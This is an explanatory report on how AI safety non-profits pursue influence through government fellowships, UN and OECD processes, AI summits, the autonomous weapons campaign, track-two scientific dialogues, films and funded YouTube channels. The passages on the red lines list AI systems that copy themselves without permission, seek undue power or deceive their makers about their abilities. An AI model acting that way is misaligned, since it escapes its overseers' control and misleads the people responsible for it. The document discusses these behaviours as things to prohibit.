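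The programme has since grown and become more bipartisan. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices have hosted fellows. Most fellows were paid $105,000 in 2023. Pay has since risen, and a new senior grade starts at $190,000, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. In 2023, Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that the programme attracted people who would not later accept a government salary.

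It is harder to tell whether Horizon now depends less on its first funder. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, shows that two of Horizon's largest gifts in 2024, totalling $10.9 million, came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which can pass on gifts without naming the original donor.

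### Whether donors buy access

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the fellowships create a conflict of interest by putting the AI industry's people in a position to write laws about AI. The wider objection is that any rich donor, whether a company or a foundation, can place people where they advise officials every day. Even without giving orders, the donor can influence policy by paying for one kind of expert, because an office that already has free advice may not look for other views. Fellows may also want their next job to be at an organisation that the same donor supports.

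Horizon defends its work by arguing that agencies need the help. Zwetsloot says that government cannot rely on companies to govern important technologies, but struggles to govern them itself because it lacks independent experts. Fellows also disagree with one another, and some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Horizon's safeguards are a good answer to the charge that donors dictate fellows' work, but they do less to address the concern about which experts get to advise, since a programme can attract people with similar priorities without screening for them. Stretton's description of fellows as the industry's staff is less convincing, because some fellows have worked on export controls, which the chipmaker Nvidia has lobbied against. But Open Philanthropy did have ties to the industry, having committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

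Outsiders can learn little about a fellow's influence, as the case of Senator Jim Banks shows. Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many Republicans already wanted to restrict China's access to chips, so Banks might have introduced the same bill anyway.

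Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs its own permanent experts. Public money for those posts would meet the need without involving donors. In the meantime, Horizon could address much of the suspicion by publishing the original source of its large gifts.

### When governments change

Influence gained through officials can disappear with the government they serve. In October 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, told colleagues that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". That month President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Advisers had been able to help write the order without waiting for Congress because it was an executive action,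 which also meant that Trump could revoke it without a vote.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, had a similar experience. It had welcomed parts of another Biden order, on building AI infrastructure on federal land. One of its staff had wanted the government to offer such land in return for cybersecurity commitments. When another staff member mentioned the order in an interview with Ball, Ball answered, "sorry we rescinded it." He disliked attaching conditions to leases because a later government could use them to demand whatever it wanted.

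Technical bodies have lasted better. The US AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, became CAISI in June 2025, and the Action Plan gave it the task of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Britain's institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, then replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. Both new governments had different priorities from their predecessors but still needed people who could test AI models.

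## Submissions and campaigns at international bodies

If one government restricts frontier AI on its own, developers in other countries can carry on. MIRI and PauseAI therefore want a treaty, and several other AI safety organisations want common international rules. Only states can sign treaties or vote at the United Nations, so a non-profit needs national delegations to adopt its ideas and defend them in negotiations.

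### Ways into an international process

A non-profit that wants regular access to the UN applies for consultative status with the Economic and Social Council. This status lets its staff enter UN buildings, circulate written statements and sometimes speak. A committee of 19 states reviews applications, and any member can delay one for years by asking more questions.

Individual processes often have simpler rules. For its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, non-profits and individuals. It also invited outside organisations to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions.

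Many non-profits hold side events, where diplomats can hear a technical argument without having to take a position on it. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes one that the Simon Institute ran with Tsinghua University at the Dialogue.

Non-profits usually gain more from a sympathetic delegation than from a side event, because a delegation can propose wording in the negotiations. A small country's mission in Geneva may have only a handful of diplomats to cover health, trade, human rights and disarmament, so a non-profit that follows one subject full time can give them draft text, explain the technology and tell them what other states have said. The diplomats still choose what to use, and their ministry can overrule them.

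Some non-profit staff and founders also join expert panels. They serve as individuals, but they can influence a text before governments see it.

### From the UN advisory body to the Global Dialogue

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause, served on the AI advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. Its 39 members also included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended measures including a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but did not propose a pause. The members wrote that states might later need a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce rules, if the risks became more serious.

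States promised the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly set them up a year later but limited them to civilian uses of AI. The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve independently of governments and companies. It presented its first report at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

Accounts of attendance at the Dialogue differ. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (CADE, 2026) gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 outside organisations. One of these organisations, the Association for Progressive Communications, an internet rights network, gave a keynote in the governmental segment, which it published as *APC's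 keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

The Dialogue made no rules, so access to it gave participants little influence over them. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a UN roadmap with steps in a set order. The Dialogue instead led to a non-binding summary by its co-chairs and a second meeting, which the UN has scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, concern AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills.

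Severe risks received less attention. According to IISD (2026), Guterres's four priorities did include red lines, which are things that AI systems must never do or that people must never use them for. But EJIL: Talk! found very little in governments' statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The EU, Australia and Uruguay stressed human rights in their statements, while the Group of 77 and China did not mention them. The most common theme across the statements was universal access to AI.

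### The OECD and the AI summits

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has a civil society council that advises its digital policy committee. The OECD also includes people from non-profits in its expert groups. Marc Rotenberg, then president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, was a member of the expert group that prepared the OECD's 2019 AI Principles.

In 2018 a coalition that Rotenberg helped lead published the *Universal Guidelines for AI*, which would require an institution to terminate an AI system "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The OECD's 2019 principles had no equivalent. In 2024 it added that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

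The OECD's addition addresses the same issue but is weaker. The coalition wanted a duty to switch a system off, whereas the OECD recommends having the means to do so and leaves the decision to whoever runs the system. The principles are also not legally binding. ChatGPT came out between the two versions of the principles and made many governments think harder about control, so the coalition may have had little influence on the addition.

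The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The British government invited FLI, CAIS, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, along with companies and other governments. There, 28 countries and the EU adopted a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction, the subject of CAIS's statement six months earlier. Still, the United States and China had both agreed to the word "catastrophic", and campaigners could quote it to them afterwards.

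At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies adopted a non-profit's proposal almost unchanged. The testing organisation METR had proposed in September 2023 that developers say in advance which AI capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with their existing protections, and stop if a model reached that point. The companies promised to set such thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

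METR obtained nearly the wording it wanted. It had already helped Anthropic with a policy of this kind, which makes its influence easier to trace than most. But the companies' promises were voluntary, and FLI's AI Safety Index found that leading developers have since weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

Later hosts had other priorities. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, The Future Society helped consult more than 10,000 citizens and about 200 expert organisations. France called the meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce large investments. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. A summit has no permanent staff or membership, so each host can change the agenda, and an organisation that persuaded the last host has to start again with the next.

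### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2025

The longest campaign of this kind concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch and other non-profits launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013 to seek a treaty banning such weapons before armies came to depend on them. States had set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding laser weapons before anyone used them widely.

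The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did to ban blinding lasers. In November 2013 its members agreed to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In 2016 they replaced the talks with a formal group of governmental experts.

FLI joined the effort in 2015 with an open letter, eventually signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, that called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter gave the campaign technical credibility it had lacked. The campaign's founders were mostly humanitarian and disarmament specialists, and diplomats could more easily doubt their account of the technology than that of the people building it. FLI followed the letter with *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Stuart Russell showed to delegates in Geneva in 2017,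 and then with a 2018 pledge by researchers and companies not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

Article 36, a British non-profit in the campaign, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It caught on because states could agree that a human should stay in control while still disagreeing about what that required. The United States never liked the phrase, and its military policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. States were still debating the idea the campaign had supplied when drafts from the Geneva talks in 2024 and 2025 settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two phrases but drops the word "meaningful".

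In 2021 the CCW's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The campaign and its allies then took the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In 2023 Austria and 43 other states sponsored the first resolution, which asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) acknowledged that the resolution did "not go far enough to call for negotiations".

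The second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations*, 2024). It set up talks in New York, which gave countries outside the CCW a place in the discussion. The third passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). It urged the Geneva group to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a fourth resolution.

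General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, as Computer Weekly points out. The votes showed how isolated the opponents were, and each resolution called for slightly more than the last. But the number of votes hardly changed after 2024, and states commit themselves to little by supporting a resolution that calls for more discussion.

### How one country can block a treaty

The CCW has 128 members and takes decisions by consensus, so a single formal objection blocks a proposal. Supporters of a treaty know that Russia or the United States can reject the final text, so they weaken their drafts in the hope of keeping both in the negotiations. A state that opposes any agreement can accept these concessions and still object at the end.

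By September 2026 the supporters had a majority. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions for the campaign, counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding agreement. It also counted 76 states that would start negotiations from the text the Geneva group had drafted, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of the 76 were members of the CCW.

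At the Geneva group's session in March 2026, Automated Decision Research recorded statements by 49 countries. Only half of the 26 most active supported a treaty, compared with about two-thirds of all UN members. Many of the treaty's supporters are small states that rarely speak, which is one reason the campaign spends so much effort on briefing them.

On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with it. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations.

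Stop Killer Robots had set out its demands in August in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). This account of the conference's decisions comes from JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

| What the campaign wanted | What states agreed on 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|
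| A mandate to negotiate | A mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |
| A legally binding agreement | A decision on legal form after the drafting |
| One year of negotiations | Two years of work, in 2027 and 2028 |
| Prohibitions and regulation | No mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", which Russia insisted on removing |
| A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | No commitment |

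Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Both positions are defensible, since the laws of war do apply to every weapon, and a treaty that the main military powers refused to join would not limit their arsenals. Most of the governments at the conference replied that states wrote the laws of war for human decisions, and that those laws leave questions about responsibility unanswered when a machine chooses the target.

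The Swiss presidency of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of FLI complained that states had settled for a 14th year of talks "while these weapons enable atrocities", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss have a point, because the experts must now draft an agreement by a fixed date, which the 2021 conference failed to require. But any member can still reject that agreement in 2028.

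Before the conference, the campaign had described a way round the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General must call a conference if a majority agrees. A majority is 65 members, and 70 had already endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations, but some of those 70 may want a treaty only if the military powers join it. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the CCW itself, by consensus, so opponents could attend and try to block the result.

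Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Norway did this with cluster munitions after talks in Geneva stalled, and the resulting 2008 treaty now has more than 100 members, though not Russia, China or the United States. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states that most want binding rules are increasingly prepared to do the same if the CCW talks stay blocked.

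Most of the world's governments support the campaign after 13 years, but there is still no treaty. The campaign could reasonably argue that a treaty would put pressure on the military powers even if they didn't join, as the ban on landmines has done. That argument is weaker for superintelligence, because a few countries could build it and a ban that left out the United States or China would leave most of the danger in place.

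### The call for AI red lines

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Three non-profit bodies organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell directs at Berkeley. More than 70 organisations supported it, and more than 200 prominent people signed at launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several former heads of state.

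The organisers asked governments to agree on international red lines, and have robust means of enforcing them in operation, by the end of 2026. They gave examples instead of a fixed list, including AI control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission, and AI that impersonates people. Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, as with FLI's statement on superintelligence, but it left governments to settle the list, the hardest part of the negotiation.

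By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, and nothing suggested they would before the deadline. Two days after the launch, the Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

Red lines became a normal subject at the UN, judging by Guterres' priorities in July. Human rights groups and the UN human rights office also held an event on them in Geneva. Participants thought some uses of AI were incompatible with human rights, and that people from affected communities should help decide where to draw the lines, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. This is a modest outcome, although Guterres had used similar language about autonomous weapons since 2023.

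The organisers gave governments 15 months to create something that the campaign on autonomous weapons had not obtained in 13 years, and their call covered a broader and less clearly defined set of dangers. The short deadline matched their view of how fast AI was improving and gave journalists a reason to cover the call. But a campaign that misses its deadline has to explain why anyone should take the next one more seriously.

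### Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists

When governments will not negotiate, scientists sometimes meet without them. Diplomats call these meetings "track two" to distinguish them from official talks. American and Soviet physicists held such meetings during the Cold War, and some of their discussions on detecting nuclear tests contributed to later treaties.

The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the best-known series on AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its conveners include Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The participants first met near Oxford in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about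 its abilities.

The scientists' joint statements are more precise than anything governments have adopted, partly because the scientists could not commit a laboratory or an army to comply and so had nothing to give up by agreeing. Chinese participants also have less freedom to criticise their government than Western ones do, so a joint statement may reflect what the Chinese government finds acceptable rather than what Chinese scientists think.

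The talks can still make later agreements between governments easier. A separate dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for several years before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries had their own reasons to want that, and no public record shows what the dialogue contributed. It may have helped mainly by letting each side learn in advance that the other would not refuse.

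### Reviewing the International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. Bengio chairs the report. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel.

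The writers sent drafts to reviewers from industry and civil society. The civil society reviewers of the first edition included GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society and SaferAI, which all work on severe risks. Others, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, are better known for work on present harms. Reviewers could point out mistakes, suggest missing research or object that a sentence went beyond its evidence. The writers decided what to change, and reviewers could not add policy demands because the report does not recommend policies.

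Reviewing the report is a quiet form of influence, but the text reaches officials who would not read a campaigner's briefing. The report names the reviewing organisations but does not publish their comments. The UN's climate panel publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If Bengio's team did the same, outsiders could see whether companies or non-profits had changed a conclusion.

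### Do these organisations speak for wealthy countries?

Most AI safety organisations are based in the United States, Britain or western Europe and are funded largely by the technology industry. Many of the forums they attend have a similar geographic bias. The UN advisory body examined seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

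Critics argue that these organisations therefore bring the worries of rich countries to everyone else. At the Global Dialogue, developing countries mostly wanted computing power, skills and a say in how companies build AI. Wang and Chen report that Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel, told the meeting that open-source AI gives countries in the global South technology they can adapt to local needs. In its submission to the White House, FLI had asked for export controls on the most dangerous models, including open ones. A government that depends on free models could fairly see such controls as a rule that others had made to its disadvantage.

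Campaigners can reasonably reply that a catastrophe caused by AI would spread beyond the countries that built the AI. They can add that a state with no AI companies of its own has few ways to reduce the risk except through international rules, and that it at least has a vote at the UN.

They can also point to autonomous weapons, where poorer countries have led. The African members of the CCW support a binding treaty as a group, and Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries that proposed negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025) describes itself as a coalition of more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries. The United States and Russia are its strongest opponents, so the charge that it speaks for the powerful is wrong in this case.

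Building that breadth took years of regional meetings and work with local partners, and an organisation with a few staff in London or California cannot skip that work. It may also have to offer countries more in return for their support. In the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. AI safety organisations that want poorer countries to support limits on frontier AI will probably need a similar bargain, in which those countries get access to safer systems. Few have yet said what they would offer.

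## Films, online video, podcasts and journalism

Most people learn about AI from what they watch, hear and read, so AI safety organisations have commissioned films, sponsored YouTube creators and started podcasts. Some of their donors also pay for journalism. The organisations can easily count views and downloads, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone thought or acted differently afterwards.

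### Slaughterbots

*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a fictional film, just under eight minutes long, about autonomous weapons. The head of an arms company presents on stage a drone small enough to sit in his hand. It recognises faces, carries three grams of explosive, and destroys a dummy's head by flying into it. He then plays footage of the drone attacking men in a car park and assures the audience, "These were all bad guys." He says a $25 million order could kill half a city.

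Then someone else gets hold of the drones. The drones kill 11 senators, and a swarm of them attacks university students. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) recounts that a newscaster asks who could have done this, and the interviewee answers, "Anyone." Stuart Russell appears as himself at the end, says that the technology already exists and calls for a ban.

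Russell had the idea for the film after failing to explain the danger in talks and interviews. He told Crowder (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a senior Pentagon official had asked his experts about autonomous weapons. They assured him that the weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malicious AI in the *Terminator* films, which was not what worried Russell. Russell wrote a one-page outline, and the production company Space Digital developed the script and came up with the executive's speech. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for the film. The drones are entirely computer-generated.

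The film also changed the campaign's argument. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) calls the campaign's earlier focus on weapons that hit civilians by accident a mistake, because American and British diplomats could answer that better AI would make weapons more accurate. The drones in *Slaughterbots* hit exactly the people their owners choose. Because nobody has to steer them, one person could launch a million at once, which would make them weapons of mass destruction. Russell hoped governments would oppose such weapons out of self-interest.

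The film premiered in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at a side event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held during UN talks. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI mistakenly thought the executive's presentation was real. The campaign's *Report on Activities* (2018) records that the governments agreed to keep talking. Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were less than even. There was still no treaty in November 2026.

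*Slaughterbots* had more success with the public. It drew over two million views in less than six weeks, and the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 70 million in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021). FLI's own YouTube channel had about 17 million views for all its videos in 2025, so most of the 70 million must have come from other channels and platforms, where they are harder to check. Russell also noticed that news outlets gradually began to illustrate stories about autonomous weapons with stills from the film instead of pictures of Terminators, the small change he had set out to achieve.

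### The dispute over realism

Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thought the film worked well as propaganda and failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. He made this case in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary hostile to a ban, quotes the four assumptions that he found questionable or fanciful:

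- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre accepted that the technology was feasible, but pointed out that militaries were already working on ways to jam, shoot down or trap small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also argued that a treaty could not prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude weapons.

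Russell's answer to the point about terrorists is persuasive. He told Crowder that someone with a few dozen drones can find human pilots for them, so autonomy matters only to someone who wants to launch tens of thousands. Making that many would require a factory, and a treaty can restrain manufacturers. Anyone can look up how to make a chemical weapon, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept large quantities off the market. The comparison is weaker for a major power that refuses to join, and Russell named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct the talks.

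Russell said he knew of no defence that would work against a large swarm. Later events have given some support to both sides. Undark describes a drone that catches other drones in a net. It was in use in Ukraine by 2024, but its maker was still developing a defence against swarms. A UN report described drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell treats this as proof that fully autonomous weapons exist, while Undark notes that a human operator is hard to rule out. Neither case involved a mass attack on civilians like the one in the film.

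Russell and three colleagues from FLI published a detailed reply to Scharre in January 2018. Scharre answered in IEEE Spectrum (2018) that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about how institutions will react to it. This describes the dispute fairly. A film can show convincingly what a weapon does to its victims, but viewers cannot judge from it whether governments would build millions of such weapons or leave cities undefended.

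FLI released a sequel, *if human: kill()*, in November 2021, shortly before the conference at which states failed to agree on treaty negotiations. The sequel proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended. This was a more specific remedy than the first film had proposed.

### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is a commercial documentary about the wider dangers and benefits of AI. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks experts what sort of world his child will live in. The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January, and Focus Features, a Hollywood distributor, released it in American cinemas on 27 March.

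People from non-profits appear in the film mainly as interviewees. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Sneha Revanur of Encode and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. Jason Matheny of RAND coined the word "apocaloptimist", according to Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review*. The film also features the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Emily Bender, who has criticised talk of extinction as hype. A non-profit can control the content of a film it commissions, as FLI could with *Slaughterbots*, but in this film the advocates had to appear alongside people who disagree with them. That may make it more credible to a sceptical viewer.

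The Center for Humane Technology, which made its name criticising social media, built a campaign around the film's release. Its *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* asks readers to bring friends, use a discussion guide and join the Human Movement, its campaign for a more humane approach to AI. A separate page for people who have seen the film offers a "roadmap" of seven principles, with specific laws and design standards. These pages gave viewers ways to act, although sign-ups don't by themselves show that the campaign had an effect.

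*The AI Doc* had a small cinema audience. It took $646,020 from 786 cinemas in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in total in the United States, according to The Numbers. If tickets averaged $12, about 70 people per cinema saw it that weekend, and about 106,000 people saw it over its whole American run. More people have probably watched it since it became available to stream, and MIRI advertises the streaming release on its website.

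Universities held screenings with discussions. NYU Tisch's *Screening* announced one for students and staff two days before the release. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes another in May, after which the panel moved the conversation from superintelligence and extinction to how society builds and regulates AI and who benefits. Organisations that hope a film will spread a particular warning cannot control what audiences discuss.

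Some policy specialists used the film as a new occasion to put pressure on Congress. The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026), which the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies republished, praised the film's coverage of both sides and argued that Congress must not stay passive. No known vote or bill resulted from this pressure.

### Paying for online video

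An organisation that wants a YouTube audience can sponsor an independent creator or start its own channel. A creator already has viewers who trust them and knows how to hold their attention, but may explain the subject less precisely than the sponsor would like. A new channel gives the organisation full control but usually starts without an audience.

ControlAI works with independent creators, who direct viewers to its tool for emailing their representatives. FLI funds the channel Siliconversations. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, has spent about $4.4 million, much of it from Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours started its own channel, AI in Context. Its first major video, about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, cost about $126,000, including $75,200 for staff time. The video did so well that a team member warned against judging the channel by it, since the next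 one would probably attract fewer viewers.

Funders have also started to train creators. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* planned to pay 20 people to make videos full time for three months. It argued that a dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 minutes of attention, an estimate from an attempt to compare the channels.

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

In September 2025, Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a common measure for these channels, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

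Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the cost gives a channel's score. Abramovitch collected views and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched 33% of a video unless the creator supplied better data. Costs include a market salary for unpaid creators. The three weights stand for:

- **Qa, the audience.** A person chosen at random from the world's population counts as 1. Most audiences should fall between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve 1,000,000,000.
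- **Qf, fidelity.** This covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to specialise in AI safety.
- **Qm, alignment.** A value of 1 means that the video carries the message the funder most wants to spread, and −1 means that it carries the opposite.

*Writing Doom* is a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd about superintelligence. A reader calculated its score in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Abramovitch's article. The film had 507,000 views. If people watched a third of it on average, the total is 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. The reader used the $20,000 prize the film won from FLI as a stand-in for its cost, which gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

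For the same film and viewers, a different but reasonable set of weights can change this result a great deal. A funder who chose 4 for the audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment would double the score to 456. Another who chose 2, 0.3 and 0.5 would reduce it to 68.

Abramovitch found that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Advertising an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement buys about the same. The gap is partly due to the quality weights, which were not applied to the advertising figures. But Mox's figure of 120 minutes per dollar is also unadjusted, and it is about 15 times the figure for advertising.

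### Disputes over the comparison

Creators soon found errors in the comparison. Miles reported that he had received about $300,000 in grants, whereas Abramovitch had estimated his costs at $1 million, partly to allow for unpaid time. Excluding the popular videos he had made for another channel, Miles's work had 46 million viewer-minutes, not 32 million. He calculated that the comparison had understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips from interviews on TikTok, said that a similar error had understated his viewing time by a factor of ten. Correcting it raised his result from 18 minutes per dollar to 160.

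The choice of minutes over views matters even more than these errors. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, doubted that the hundredth minute someone watches does as much good as the first. Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, using the data available before most of the corrections:

| Channel | Estimated cost | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok account | $24,000 | 217 |
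| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution (podcast) | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

The TikTok account had one of the lowest scores in Abramovitch's original ranking and came first in this one. Abramovitch defended counting minutes by asking when anyone had acted because of a video under a minute long. A commenter answered that a short clip can lead YouTube or TikTok to show someone more videos on the subject. The creator of AI Species estimated that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times as much for a view of a long video as for a view of a short one. This seems to support Abramovitch, but advertisers are paying for the chance to sell something, and long videos also have room for more advertisements.

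The audience weight is based on the assumption that some viewers are worth far more than others. Abramovitch suggested income as a rough guide, which would make the average American worth about seven times as much as the average person worldwide, but would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami. Miles's audience received a weight of 12, partly because nearly all of the roughly 50 people Abramovitch asked had named him first. Most of them were at a co-working space and a social event in San Francisco. These weights make sense for a funder who wants to recruit researchers, but would be a poor guide for an organisation that needs votes, because the developer's vote counts as much as the student's.

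Manifund, which published the comparison, also had an interest in the result. It raises money for AI safety videos, and Austin Chen of Manifund wrote in the introduction that it might do more of this, including a fellowship at Mox. Abramovitch published the data and invited corrections, which allowed outsiders to find the mistakes. One commenter noted that the list leaves out channels that failed, so funding new creators can be expected to bring a lower average return than the listed channels achieved.

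### Counting emails instead of minutes

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argued that funders who want viewers to act should count the actions viewers take. In May 2025, Siliconversations published a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives through ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but produced many fewer emails, according to Trazzi's conversations with staff at both.

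The two videos had different aims. Trazzi thinks Siliconversations did better because it kept returning to the request, whereas most videos explain the risk and put a link in the description. An explainer may still help someone change careers years later, which a count of emails would not measure.

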